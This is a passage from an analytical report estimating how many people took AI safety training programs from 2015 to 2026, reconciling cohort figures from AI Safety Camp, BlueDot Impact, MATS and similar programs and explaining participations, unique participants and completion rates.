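# How many people have passed through AI safety entry programs, 2015 to 2026

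## What is counted, and in which records

AI safety entry programs, which have run since 2015, are workshops, courses, bootcamps and fellowships that prepare people to work on reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. No official body counts the participants, so anyone who wants a total has to combine the programs' own announcements, alumni profiles and a few one-off estimates, which do not all measure the same thing.

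Technical researchers in AI safety study how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to test whether they do. OpenAI listed safety evaluation, robustness, the oversight of AI agents and severe misuse among its priorities for a fellowship that began in September 2026. Governance specialists work on laws, standards and company policies. The field also employs operations staff, grantmakers and "fieldbuilders", who recruit and train other people. A degree is one way into the field, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, describes fellowships as seemingly the default route for researchers. This is partly because employers are cautious about newcomers. MATS, a research fellowship based in Berkeley and London, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that very selective hiring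 was keeping promising candidates out. A program of a few months gives a newcomer a mentor, some knowledge of the field and a piece of work to show an employer.

### Kinds of program

A workshop lasts a few days. The Global Challenges Project held a three-day residential workshop in Oxford in June 2026, and the Human-Aligned AI Summer School in Prague ran for four days in July. *AI Safety Events & Training* (2026), the weekly newsletter of the directory site AISafety.com, lists both but doesn't give the number of places.

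An introductory course is a part-time programme of reading and discussion, usually online, that requires little prior knowledge. AI Safety Collab, which supplies local groups with a shared curriculum, runs an eight-week course with an optional four-week project. Enrolment can be large because organisers can add a discussion group for each extra facilitator they find. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, lists a completed introductory course with 236 participants in more than 30 countries.

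Bootcamps are short, intensive programs that teach technical skills through exercises, although some now teach governance. Cohorts are small, partly because organisers often house and feed everyone. ML4Good takes about 20 people to each of its eight-day camps and provides free tuition, accommodation and meals. ARENA, a five-week machine-learning bootcamp in London, had 26 in-person participants in May and June 2026.

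A research fellowship admits participants selectively to carry out a research project, usually under a mentor. Most last two to six months. LASR Labs, for example, runs for 13 weeks, full-time and in person in London. Cohort sizes vary widely. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, while AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026* offered six places for eight weeks of remote work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the acceptance rates of many research fellowships below 3%, based on its author's own research, which was unpublished at the time.

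Part-time remote research programs fall between the course and the full-time fellowship. SPAR pairs participants with mentors for three months at 5 to 20 hours a week and does not require research experience. AI Safety Camp puts people into online project teams, also for three months. Including programs like these in a count of "fellows" can raise it by hundreds, because SPAR alone expected to accept over 200 mentees in autumn 2025.

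A program's name is a poor guide to how much work its participants did. OAISI, a student group in Oxford, called its 2025 introductory course a fellowship. The course involved two hours a week for six weeks, in groups of five to eight with a facilitator. A count of everyone with the title "fellow" would therefore combine people who had done 12 hours of reading and discussion with people who had done three months of full-time research.

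### From applications to unique participants

Published figures mix at least six units: applications, offers, places taken, completions, participations and unique participants. Applications can far outnumber offers. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of the program's admissions data, reports 2,203 applications for the summer 2026 cohort. Of these, 804 reached the stage where applicants choose particular mentors, mentors ranked 189, and 126 led to offers. The other 63 ranked applicants went on a waiting list.

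Seven people had two entries each, and MATS (2026) kept only one per person to reach its count of 2,203 applications. Applicants could also choose several research tracks, so the track figures overlap. The five tracks add up to 3,465 applications and 186 offers, but the true totals were 2,203 and 126.

Adding cohorts together counts more people repeatedly. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of summer 2026 applicants said they had applied to an earlier cohort. People also apply to several programs at once. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, the blogger yeedrag (2025) described applying to MATS and other programs in a single season. Ten programs with 1,000 applications each may therefore have far fewer than 10,000 distinct applicants.

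The number of offers can differ from the number of participants, because some people decline and organisers may or may not fill their places from a waiting list. The number of planned places is even less certain as a guide to attendance. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* observes that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so capacity can overstate attendance. Some announcements give a different figure, such as the more than 130 projects SPAR advertised for spring 2026, where the number of participants depends on how many people join each project.

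Some participants drop out. AI Safety Collab reported a completion rate of 63% for its earlier courses. If that rate held for the course of 236 people on CeSIA's list, about 149 would have finished. Either number could fairly be given as the size of the course, and a reader who sees only one cannot tell whether it includes the people who dropped out. The gap probably matters less for residential bootcamps, where people set aside time and travel to attend, than for online courses that they fit around a job.

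A participation is one person taking one program once. A unique participant is a person counted once, however many times they took part. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* includes a testimonial from someone who was in both the 2022 and 2024 cohorts of its fellowship, which counts as two participations and one unique participant. MATS reports that about 75% of its fellows continue into a funded extension. This is part of the same program, so a fellow who continues still counts as one participation. Counting the extension as a second program would turn 120 fellows into 210 participations.

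### One entrant, three participations

Suppose a computer science student, Mara, takes an eight-week introductory course in the autumn of 2024 and goes to an eight-day bootcamp the next summer. She then applies to three research fellowships and gets into none. In 2026 she reapplies to two of them, gets into one, completes it and finds a job at a safety organisation.

Mara applied seven times, once to the course, once to the bootcamp and five times to fellowships. She received three offers, took all three places and completed all three programs. She is therefore one unique participant with three participations, and she now fills one job. Each organiser counted her correctly, but adding their counts gives three people instead of one.

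Mara's job can also be counted three times. A program's conversion rate is the share of its participants who hold an AI safety role at a stated later date, so she raises the rates of the course, the bootcamp and the fellowship. Each rate may be accurate for its own program, but multiplying each by its program's headcount and adding the results counts her as three new workers.

Her route is a normal one. A comment under *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for*, a forum post of August 2025, describes much the same path: an introductory course, early attempts at the competitive paid fellowships, a less competitive unpaid program such as SPAR or AI Safety Camp, and then the paid fellowships again, usually alongside a university degree. MATS advises people to join research programs such as SPAR and bootcamps such as ARENA or ML4Good before applying. So repeat participation is partly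 intended. Christopher Clay examined 647 alumni profiles for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that about a fifth had done at least one other fellowship.

### Yearly flow, cumulative total and stock

Throughput is the number of participations in a program, or in all programs, in one year. It depends on how often a program runs and how many people it takes each time. A fellowship that runs three cohorts of 120 a year instead of two raises its throughput from 240 to 360.

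A cumulative total adds up the yearly flows since a program began, so it never falls. "More than 500 alumni" is a cumulative total, and it stays true even if the program takes nobody this year or most of the 500 have moved into other work.

The stock is the number of people employed in AI safety at a given moment. It changes from one year to the next according to a simple identity:

stock this year = stock last year + people who joined − people who left

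Suppose a program admits 100 new people a year for five years. Half of each cohort find safety jobs, and each year a tenth of the alumni already in such jobs leave them. The yearly flow is 100 throughout, and the cumulative total reaches 500. The stock of employed alumni grows from 50 in the first year to 95 in the second and about 205 in the fifth. Dividing one of these numbers by another without care gives a meaningless result. For instance, comparing the 500 with one year's vacancies would be wrong, since most of those people were looking for work in earlier years.

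The AI safety workforce also includes people who never took an entry program. Estimates of its size often use full-time equivalents (FTE), in which two half-time workers count as one. If half of a cohort finds jobs, the FTE total may therefore not rise by the number of people hired.

### The records

No single kind of record covers all of these units, and some kinds overlap. The last column of the table shows the unit each kind comes closest to counting.

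| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out | Nearest unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program websites | Dates, length, entry requirements, often the places planned for the next cohort | How many people came and finished; often the size of earlier cohorts | Planned places |
| Organisers' retrospectives | Attendance in one cohort, participants' ratings, early career outcomes | Later careers; people who ignore surveys; most attendance at other programs | Places taken or completions |
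| Published fellow lists | Names, which make it possible to spot repeats; sometimes earlier programs | People who prefer not to appear; programs that a biography omits | Places taken, by name |
| LinkedIn profiles | One person's sequence of programs and jobs across organisations | Anyone who did not post the program | Unique participants, incomplete |
| Program directories | Which programs were open, when and where | Cohort sizes, with rare exceptions; whether an announced run took place | Runs of a program |
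| Funders' grant records | Recipient, amount, date and purpose; sometimes a planned headcount | Actual attendance; programs with other sources of money | Planned places |

Retrospectives are probably the best source for the size of a single cohort, since organisers know whom they taught. Their evidence on careers needs more caution. ARENA, for example, assesses each run against four criteria it set itself, including faster career moves into AI safety. Alumni surveys have a further weakness because answering is optional, and engaged or successful alumni are more likely to respond. The analysis of MATS admissions notes this problem in the program's own survey and treats the results as an upper bound.

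Fellow lists help avoid counting the same person twice. One biography in ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* mentions that the fellow had attended the sixth run of ARENA, so a reader could match the two lists and count that person once. This works only where both programs publish names or the biography is complete.

LinkedIn covers many programs in one place, but unevenly. Clay estimated that his sample of profiles covered a third to a half of all alumni of the nine fellowships he chose, which implies a total of roughly 1,300 to 1,900. He also warned that people are much less likely to list less competitive programs. A LinkedIn count will therefore tend to understate both the number of participants and the number of programs each took, and the error is likely to be worst for introductory courses, which have the most participants.

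Records of the size of every past cohort would remove much of the guesswork, but none of the general directories appears to keep them. AI Safety Support, a field-building organisation, opened an early directory to the public in January 2023. *Announcing aisafety.training* described it as a living document of programs, deadlines and dates for people deciding where to apply. AISafety.com has since improved its own listings. Its 2026 announcement of the redesign, *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs*, mentions new details on entry bar and on cost or stipend, and a list of recurring programs, but not cohort size. The *Fellowships List* covers more than 60 fellowships and lets users filter by location, timing, compensation and eligibility.

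The AISafety.com newsletter is closer to an archive, because old issues stay online. Its four issues from 21 May to 12 June 2026 announced 17 training programs, counting each run separately, but gave no cohort sizes. CeSIA's list of courses comes closest to a record of past cohort sizes. It keeps completed runs and reports 236 participants for one, but most of the neighbouring entries only describe the format.

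Directories can still supply the number of planned runs, which can be multiplied by a typical cohort size to estimate participations. The newsletter's 5 June issue lists four ML4Good camps in Europe for September and October 2026. ML4Good gives its usual cohort as about 20, so these camps should produce roughly 80 participations. This forecast doesn't show how many participants will already have taken a course elsewhere.

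## Early workshops and AI Safety Camp

The earliest program in this record came from two Californian nonprofits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on the mathematics of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught reasoning skills at residential workshops. In July 2015, when very few people worked full-time on AI safety, they started the MIRI Summer Fellows Program for people who might do technical research on alignment. They later added a shorter workshop, AI Risk for Computer Scientists. The separate Human-Aligned AI Summer School began in Prague in 2018.

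| Program | Run | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI Summer Fellows Program | July 2015, three weeks | Gap; organisers wanted at least 14 |
| | June 2016, 16 days | 14 |
| | 2017 | Gap |
| | June–July 2018, as the AI Summer Fellows Program | Gap; 20–24 planned |
| | August 2019, 16 days | Gap |
| AI Risk for Computer Scientists | From February 2018; number of runs is a gap | Gap |
| Human-Aligned AI Summer School | August 2018 | Gap |
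| | Second and third schools, before July 2024; exact years are a gap | Gap |
| | July 2024, July 2025 and July 2026 | Gap |

MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) gives the only firm number, 14 attendees. They ranged from undergraduates to startup founders and assistant professors. They began with a four-day CFAR retreat, took a two-day course on MIRI's research agenda and then spent three days researching topics together. MIRI had already taken on one full-time and two part-time researchers from the 2015 group.

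The 2017 run is an inference from CFAR and MIRI (2019), which called the August 2019 program the fifth annual one. The 2018 figure is the number of participants given in the announcement, CFAR and MIRI's *AI Summer Fellows Program*, and nothing confirms that they all came. If each of the five runs had between 14 and 24 people, total attendance was 70 to 120.

AI Risk for Computer Scientists may have been larger. Each workshop lasted four or five days, and in 2019 CFAR and MIRI said they ran one about every two months. Informal recollections put the number as high as nine a year, with about 15 people at each. At six to nine workshops a year, there would have been 180 to 270 participations in 2018 and 2019 alone, more than in all five summer programs together. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* web page says only that MIRI was not actively planning any more workshops as of 2023.

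The summer school numbers its editions, but its announcements give no attendance figures. *Announcing Human-aligned AI Summer School* (2024) calls that year's school the fourth, and *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2026* (2026) announces the sixth. The school's capacity is also unclear. *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025* (2025) reports that places were still available in late June, less than a month before the school began.

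### AI Safety Camp, edition by edition

AI Safety Camp kept much better records. It began when Linda Linsefors went to a conference in London in November 2017 looking for other people to do safety research with. A group of volunteers formed around the idea and ran the first camp five months later. Participants prepared online for about six weeks, then spent ten days in person on research projects in small teams.

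The table uses AI Safety Camp's own statistics on its first ten editions. From the eighth edition onwards, "research leads" proposed the projects and chose their own teams. The organisers count these leads separately, so their number appears after a plus sign.

| Edition | Date and place | Applicants | Accepted | Joined | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2018, Gran Canaria | 31 | 27 | 20 | 5 |
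| 2 | October 2018, near Prague | 57 | 37 | 27 | 10 |
| 3 | April–May 2019, Madrid | 69 | 40 | 28 | 9 |
| 4 | May 2020, online | 36 | 32 | 24 | 6 |
| 5 | January–May 2021, online | 39 | 23 | 22 | 12 |
| 6 | January–June 2022, online | 229 | 49 | 45 | 13 |
| 7 | October 2022, near Prague | Invitation only | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| 8 | January–June 2023, online | 219 + 22 | 81 + 14 | 65 + 14 | 16 |
| 9 | January–April 2024, online | 240 + 40 | 156 + 24 | 122 + 24 | 29 |
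| 10 | January–April 2025, online | 418 + 51 | 173 + 31 | 156 + 31 | 31 |
| 11 | January–April 2026, online | Gap | Gap | Gap | 27 projects listed |

The first ten editions had 589 participations in total, 69 of them by research leads. The organisers give a lower total of about 402 people who "left camp". This matches the sum for the first nine editions, including leads, so it seems to omit the tenth. The organisers also recorded about 39 repeat attendants. If these were 39 extra attendances across all ten editions, roughly 550 different people took part.

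Other documents give slightly different numbers for the same camps. The AI Safety Camp organisers wrote in their 2018 report on the first camp that 32 people applied and that they accepted 25, four of whom could not come, which leaves 21. AI Safety Camp (2023) reported 14 teams for the eighth camp, two fewer than in the statistics. The organisers' fundraising appeal for the eleventh camp, on the funding site Manifund, gives 405 applications and 32 projects for the tenth.

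Counts differ most for the ninth edition. The table gives 146 people, but Linsefors (2024), in *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, gives 159. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the organisers commissioned, used 130 for the participants who were not leads. Adding one lead for each of the 29 teams would give 159, which may explain the larger figure.

Completion is harder to determine. The statistics list 122 team members joining the ninth camp and 108 "leaving" it, which apparently means that 108 were still there at the end. They also list 108 for the tenth camp, with the same costs and survey scores as the ninth. According to a note, some fields still need filling in, so the second 108 is almost certainly left over from the year before.

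For 2026, only a project count is available. AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* lists 27 public projects, which would have about 160 participants if teams averaged six people, including the lead, as they did in the tenth edition. Some projects may have fallen through before or during the camp, as five did in 2024.

### From residential to remote

Housing limited the size of the first camps. The organisers had reserved a 12-person apartment for the pilot in Gran Canaria, but had to book a whole hostel when more than 30 people applied. The three residential camps of 2018 and 2019 cost between €547 and €750 per participant.

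The organisers had planned the fourth camp for Toronto, but COVID-19 forced it online in 2020. Attendance didn't rise at first. The fourth camp kept the ten-day format and had 24 participants, four fewer than Madrid, and the fifth ran for about four months and had 22. Applications also fell, from 69 in 2019 to 36 in 2020 and 39 in 2021.

The growth came in 2022, when applications jumped to 229 and 45 people joined. By 2025 the camp had 187 participants including leads, nearly seven times as many as in Madrid. Going online made that scale affordable, but from 2023 the research leads also took over choosing team members, which probably mattered as much. That had been the most time-consuming part of running the camp, according to AI Safety Camp's appeal for funds for the tenth edition. Two staff were then enough to run the ninth edition. Its only recorded operating cost was a $160 software subscription,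 although stipends came to another $93,600.

In autumn 2022, the organisers returned to Prague for one invitation-only edition. It had eleven participants and cost roughly $2,000 per person, compared with $67 per person to run the online edition earlier that year.

What counted as participation also changed. The early camps required ten days away from home after the online preparation. The 2026 edition required 10 hours a week from mid-January to mid-April, or about 140 hours that people could fit around a degree or a job. Membership of online teams was also less clearly defined. The organisers of the eighth edition left 38 external collaborators out of the attendance figure, and counting them would raise it from 79 to 117. In the ninth edition, the organisers stopped separating collaborators from team members.

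### Why the early counts are weak

Invitation-only events are harder to check because they have no public call and no applicant numbers, though some publish participants' names. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists 13 participants at a weekend workshop in Berkeley in July 2018. The headcount is exact, but it is weak evidence of how many people were entering the field, because nearly all the participants were already research interns at MIRI or at a Berkeley university centre. Linsefors attended the workshop three months after the first AI Safety Camp.

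In the summer of 2016, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held a 22-day series of talks and workshops for AI scientists. According to MIRI, over 50 people attended, with an average of 15 present on any one day. Counting everyone who attended gives a figure more than three times as large as counting average daily attendance.

The same people turn up repeatedly. According to a comment under *Human-Aligned AI Summer School*, an attendee's summary of the first school, there was "substantial overlap" between its organisers and participants and those of the AI Safety Camp in Prague two months later. The 40 people accepted for the Madrid camp included seven of its organisers, five of whom had been participants before. At the online camp in 2025, at least nine of the 31 research leads were alumni. One 2020 participant returned years later to lead a project and then won a place on the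 ERA fellowship, making three participations over about five years.

Many participants were also already in the field or on their way into it. The organisers of the first camp knew of at least two people who had changed their career plans towards AI safety, and explained that many of the others were already junior researchers or had decided on AI safety before the camp.

Arb Research looked up the careers of 101 participants in AI Safety Camp's fourth to sixth editions. Twenty-one had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but never before it. Excluding those with earlier research experience in related areas left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers had plausibly changed direction. The total of 101 is itself uncertain. Only 91 people joined those editions according to the organisers' statistics, while 104 were on the accepted lists. Arb may have counted some people who never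 came, since its figure of 32 participants for the fourth edition equals the number accepted.

### A total for 2018

The best records before 2020 are from 2018, but estimates of that year's total still differ by a factor of two. The low estimate below leaves out the summer school because its attendance is unknown. The high estimate assumes 50 people attended, which is purely a guess.

| Program in 2018 | Low | High | Assumption |
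|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, April | 20 | 21 | Later statistics, or the 2018 report |
| AI Safety Camp, October | 27 | 27 | Organisers' statistics |
| AI Summer Fellows Program | 20 | 24 | All planned places filled |
| AI Risk for Computer Scientists | 90 | 135 | Six or nine workshops of 15 people |
| Human-Aligned AI Summer School | 0 | 50 | Left out, or a guess |
| **Participations** | **157** | **257** | |
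| **Unique participants** | **131** | **257** | A fifth took two programs, or nobody did |

The low estimate of unique participants in 2018 assumes that a fifth of them took two programs and the rest took one, based on the overlap of about a fifth that Clay found among fellowship alumni. At that rate, 100 people would account for 120 participations, so the year's 157 participations would represent about 131 people. The high estimate assumes that nobody took more than one program, which is unlikely given the comment about the Prague events.

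Only the two camps have recorded attendance, and they account for 47 or 48 participations. The computer science workshops make up more than half of either total, but their figures are based on a frequency from 2019 and an informal cohort size. A list of those workshops with dates and attendance would narrow the range more than further work on the camps.

Both totals also include people who already worked on AI safety. Excluding them would require records of what each person did beforehand. For 2018, the closest available evidence is the camp organisers' remark about junior researchers.

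## BlueDot Impact's courses, 2021 to 2026

In early 2021, EA Cambridge tested an online introductory course on AI safety. EA Cambridge was a local group in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Cambridge already had a discussion group on AI safety, but newcomers often lacked the background to follow it and didn't come back. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo offered to put together a curriculum that started from the basics. Ten leaders of AI safety groups from around the world tried it for seven weeks, in two discussion groups of five.

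The team behind that course went on to found BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that now says it has trained more than 10,000 people. AI Safety Camp's first ten editions had 589 participations combined, so misreading BlueDot's figures could distort a total for the whole field far more than any error in the camp's records.

### From discussion groups to monthly courses

The second round, in the summer of 2021, was open to the public. The main organiser expected about 50 applications and received 268. EA Cambridge accepted 168 people, who read for about two hours a week and met for an hour and a half in groups of about five. Afterwards they could spend around ten hours on their own project. Three of the 28 facilitators specialised in governance.

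The next round of the alignment course, in January 2022, drew 450 applications, and the organisers made 342 offers. They struggled to find enough facilitators and sent last-minute messages to people they knew. The team, which had also run a course on alternative proteins, founded BlueDot Impact that August to focus solely on courses, according to its launch announcement.

During 2023, BlueDot redesigned the alignment course and built new ones on AI governance and pandemics, according to BlueDot Impact's *Who we are*. Earlier rounds had already included a governance track. The pandemics pilot had 100 participants from medicine, public health and synthetic biology. The team had previously needed four or five months to launch a course, but by the end of 2023 it could launch one every month, and it planned to do so throughout 2024.

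BlueDot Impact's *About us* dates the start of monthly courses to 2025 instead. Both accounts may be right. In 2024 BlueDot planned to launch some course each month, but it still expected to start a new run of its alignment course only every four months, according to *AI Alignment Course*, a page from AI Safety Fundamentals, its brand for AI safety courses. By March 2026 a single course, AGI Strategy, was starting every month.

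Adam Jones (2024) wrote in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that the number of facilitators had usually limited how many places BlueDot could offer. BlueDot responded by hiring "teaching fellows" on short contracts to lead five to ten groups each. With six to nine students in a group, each fellow could teach 30 to 90 students at once.

BlueDot also introduced one-week courses. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Fast-Track* took about 15 hours over five consecutive days, and its *AI Alignment Fast-Track* ran from Monday to Friday. BlueDot Impact's *5 day intro to transformative AI course* offered 20 places in each run. BlueDot's current courses each have a faster and a slower version with the same content. *AGI Strategy* takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks, and *Technical AI Safety* takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks.

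These changes affect what one participation represents. In 2024, the alignment course consisted of eight weeks of reading and discussion and then a four-week project, at roughly five hours a week. A student spent about 60 hours on it, which counted as one participation. BlueDot now recommends taking AGI Strategy before the technical course, and it has made the project a separate 30-hour course called the Project Sprint. Someone who takes all three spends 85 hours and counts as three participations. The number of participations can therefore grow faster than the amount of teaching or the number of people.

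### Yearly figures or running totals

BlueDot's history page lists 400 participants for 2022, 900 people trained for 2023, 3,500 for 2024 and "over 10,000" for 2026, with no number for 2025. BlueDot's course pages give the same 10,000 as the number of people trained since 2022, so the 2026 figure is a running total. BlueDot doesn't say whether the earlier figures are yearly or running totals, so the table shows them both ways.

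| Period | If yearly: trained in period | If yearly: total at end | If running totals: trained in period | If running totals: total at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 2023 | 900 | 1,300 | 500 | 900 |
| 2024 | 3,500 | 4,800 | 2,600 | 3,500 |
| 2025 and 2026 so far | Over 5,200 | Over 10,000 | Over 6,500 | Over 10,000 |

The figure of 900 fairly clearly covers 2023 alone. BlueDot Impact's *Case for support 2024 2026*, a fundraising document from mid-2024, states that the organisation trained 800 people in 2023, and a running total of 900 would leave room for only 500 that year. The difference between 800 and 900 equals the size of the pandemics pilot, so one figure may leave out biosecurity, but BlueDot doesn't explain the difference.

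The 2024 figure is less certain. In the same document, BlueDot expected to train about 3,000 people in 2024 and about 5,000 in 2025. A yearly figure of 3,500 would be a little above its 2024 forecast. It would take about nine runs at BlueDot's planning size of 400 students each, which fits a plan to launch a course every month. The yearly figures add up to 4,800 by the end of 2024, close to the total of about 5,000 in BlueDot Impact's 2025 *Course portfolio vision*.

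BlueDot's stated total of 2,000 in mid-2024 is some evidence against the yearly reading. If that reading is right, BlueDot trained about 700 people in the first half of 2024 and 2,800 in the second, which is possible but means the pace quadrupled.

Later totals raise a similar doubt. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact* preserves a copy of the organisation's homepage from 20 March 2026, which lists "6,000+ alumni". Starting from 4,800, BlueDot would have added about 1,200 people in nearly 15 months, after adding 3,500 in 2024. It would then have added about 4,000 in roughly half a year to reach 10,000.

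A third reading is that the 2023 figure is yearly but 3,500 is a running total. BlueDot would then have trained 2,200 people in 2024 and about 2,500 between then and March 2026. These numbers are less uneven, but 2,200 is well below the forecast for 2024. This reading would also mean that the history page switched from a yearly figure to a running total between 2023 and 2024.

The yearly reading is the best supported of the three. BlueDot spent part of 2025 replacing its courses, which could explain a slow year, and the homepage figure may also have been out of date. The jump from 6,000 to 10,000 is therefore weak evidence of how many people joined in the summer of 2026. It is safest to leave the entry for 2025 blank.

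### BlueDot's other figures

The 400 participants reported for 2022 exceed the 342 offers made for that year's alignment course, so the two figures probably cover different things. The governance track that ran alongside the alignment course may account for the other 58 or so, or BlueDot may have rounded a total that includes other courses. BlueDot calls the 2022 course its first in AI safety, although the same team had taught 168 people the summer before. Its running total starts in 2022 and excludes them.

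When BlueDot later looked up how many of its 2022 students were working on AI safety, it used all 342 people offered a place as the denominator, whether or not they attended.

The gap is larger in January 2025. On the yearly reading, BlueDot had trained about 4,800 people by then, but AI Safety Fundamentals was still inviting people to join a "2,000+ strong community" of people who had taken its courses. Its *AI Governance Course* also advertised "2000+ course alumni".

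Leaving out biosecurity students can't account for much of the gap between 2,000 and 4,800. The community covered only the AI safety courses, but biosecurity would have needed about 2,800 students to make up the difference, and the only biosecurity headcount BlueDot has published is 100, for the pilot. The gap could have more to do with counting only people who finished, since 2,000 is 42% of 4,800, close to the share of students who submitted projects in 2024. The simplest explanation is that BlueDot hadn't updated the page, because it also gave 2,000 as the total number of people it had trained by mid-2024.

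Some of BlueDot's pages give outdated totals. In July 2026, a BlueDot summary still put the total at over 5,000, four months after the homepage had reached 6,000. An undated profile on the jobs site Impactpool gives over 7,000. The date someone copied a page doesn't show when BlueDot reached the total on it, so arranging these figures by size doesn't establish steady growth.

The latest total, over 10,000 people since 2022, includes biosecurity students. BlueDot Impact's *Biosecurity* gives the same figure and describes biosecurity as one of three programs. The number entering AI safety courses must be lower, but nobody outside BlueDot can calculate it without a breakdown by course.

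It is also unclear whether BlueDot counts a person again for each new course. It refers to "people" and "alumni", which suggests unique participants, but it also says that most people start with AGI Strategy and then specialise. If the 10,000 figure counted participations and a quarter of students had taken a second course, it would represent 8,000 people.

### Completion

BlueDot has not published a completion rate for the 10,000 as a whole. Its reviews of individual alignment courses and the record of the 2021 round give several measures that don't quite match.

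| Course | Attendance | Submitted a project |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2021 | 71% came to at least three-quarters of the discussions | Not published |
| January 2022 | No reliable record | Not published |
| February 2023 | No reliable record | 17% |
| March 2024 | 71% came to the eighth session | 36% |
| June 2024 | 67% came to the eighth session | 50% |

The gap in attendance data for 2022 and early 2023 cannot be filled because BlueDot did not track attendance at the time and its facilitators reported it inconsistently. During 2023, BlueDot built its own video-call system to record who attended.

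In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Adam Jones (2024) suggested that attendance slipped between the two 2024 courses because the second was a week longer. He thought changes to the project phase had helped more students stay to the end. Students now kept the same discussion group, worked from templates and set goals at regular check-ins. BlueDot rated 56% of the submitted projects as high-quality, so 28% of all participants produced a high-quality project, compared with 15% in the March course.

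The completion rate depends heavily on how it is measured. In the March course, the average drop-out rate was 17%, which suggests that most people finished, but only about 30% missed no more than one session. For the October 2024 course, BlueDot gave certificates to students who submitted a project. By that standard, the June course would have a completion rate of 50%, although two-thirds of its students were still attending in the eighth session.

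Some accepted students never attended a session, so a total based on acceptances would include people who never took part. In his review of the March course, Jones gave average attendance with and without these students. Professionals averaged 7.6 sessions with non-attenders included and 8.5 with them excluded, which implies that about 11% never came. For undergraduates, the averages were 5.9 and 7.6, which implies about 22%.

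If the 10,000 includes everyone BlueDot accepted, the 2024 rates would mean that 7,100 people were still attending in the eighth session and 3,600 submitted a project. These estimates assume that the newer courses resemble the old ones, but the one-week versions may lose fewer people, and the submission rate doesn't apply to any course without a project phase.

### AI Safety Collab

AI Safety Collab is a project of the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS). Local groups advertise the course and supply facilitators if they can. ENAIS provides templates, training and a shared pool of facilitators for groups that have too few. In the summer 2025 round, students could choose a technical track based on the *AI Safety Atlas*, an online textbook, or a governance track based on BlueDot's curriculum.

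In announcing a newer course, the *Better Futures Fellowship*, the organisers report that their 11 runs of various AI safety courses have had 2,361 applicants, more than 1,000 participants and 173 trained facilitators. That is an average of about 215 applicants and more than 90 participants per run. They do not break the figures down by run or say how many people took part more than once.

Of the 118 people who applied to the winter 2023 run, 63 attended at least one session. Weekly attendance fell from about 90% at the start to about 40% by the eighth week. Thirty people completed the course (48% of those who attended and 25% of those who applied), half of them in governance and half in alignment. Fewer than five submitted projects.

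Both rates are below the 63% that AI Safety Collab later reported for its earlier runs. Other runs may have had higher completion rates, or the organisers may have calculated the rate differently. At 63%, a little over 600 of the 1,000 participants would have finished, compared with about 480 at the winter 2023 rate. The total may have grown since, because the organisers have kept adding runs. Applications for *AI Safety Collab Winter 2026* closed on 14 January.

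### University groups

Student groups run many more introductory courses, and nobody appears to have published a count of the people who take them. In its 2024 fundraising document, BlueDot Impact estimated that about 100 student groups, including groups at Cambridge, Harvard, Oxford and Stanford, ran their own versions of its courses. These groups used BlueDot's reading lists but organised the teaching themselves, so BlueDot's total for those years probably doesn't include their students.

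Multiplying 100 groups by a typical size gives an unreliable estimate because group sizes vary so much. The student organisers of the *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* have received over 100 applications each semester and accepted about half, or about 100 participants a year. If every group were that large, student groups would teach 10,000 people a year, as many as BlueDot has trained since 2022. If each taught one discussion group of six people a year, the total would be 600. The true figure is probably much nearer 600, since a group with that many applicants is unlikely to be typical.

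Some university teaching also falls outside the usual idea of an entry program. CeSIA's list of courses includes a seven-week reading group in Vancouver and a course at two French universities, ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay, with seven two-hour sessions and a project. The French course is part of a master's degree, so some students may have taken it for the credits without planning to work on AI safety.

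Student groups' counts also overlap with those of the larger providers. A group that joins AI Safety Collab can count its students while ENAIS includes the same people in the 1,000. BlueDot planned to open its course platform to student groups in 2025, partly to collect data on participants. If it did and added those students to its own count, some of the growth since 2024 would come from people student groups were already teaching.

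## Machine-learning bootcamps

A machine-learning bootcamp usually takes 20 to 35 people, while BlueDot can teach hundreds in one run of a course, but bootcamp participants do far more work. ARENA wanted participants in its second, six-week bootcamp to spend at least 240 hours on the material, eight times the length of BlueDot's technical course.

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, ran two bootcamps called MLAB (Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp). Redwood's *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment Bootcamp* reports 28 participants in the first, in January 2022, and about 40 planned places in the second, that August. The following winter Redwood ran REMIX, in which participants studied the internal workings of language models to try to explain how the models produce particular behaviours. Because REMIX was a research program, it could also count as a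 short fellowship, so a total for the field should include it only once.

ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) based its curriculum partly on MLAB's. Its participants work at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that several AI safety organisations share. After an optional first week on the basics, they spend a week each on the internals of language models, reinforcement learning and model evaluations, then a week on a project of their own.

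ML4Good began in France in 2022 and teaches a broader introduction to AI safety alongside the coding. Its camps were all technical before ML4Good's *ML4G is launching its first ever governance bootcamp* announced a governance camp for July 2025. The table leaves out the governance camps.

| Run | Date | Applicants | Places | Took part | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAB 1 | January 2022 | Gap | 30 | 28 | Gap |
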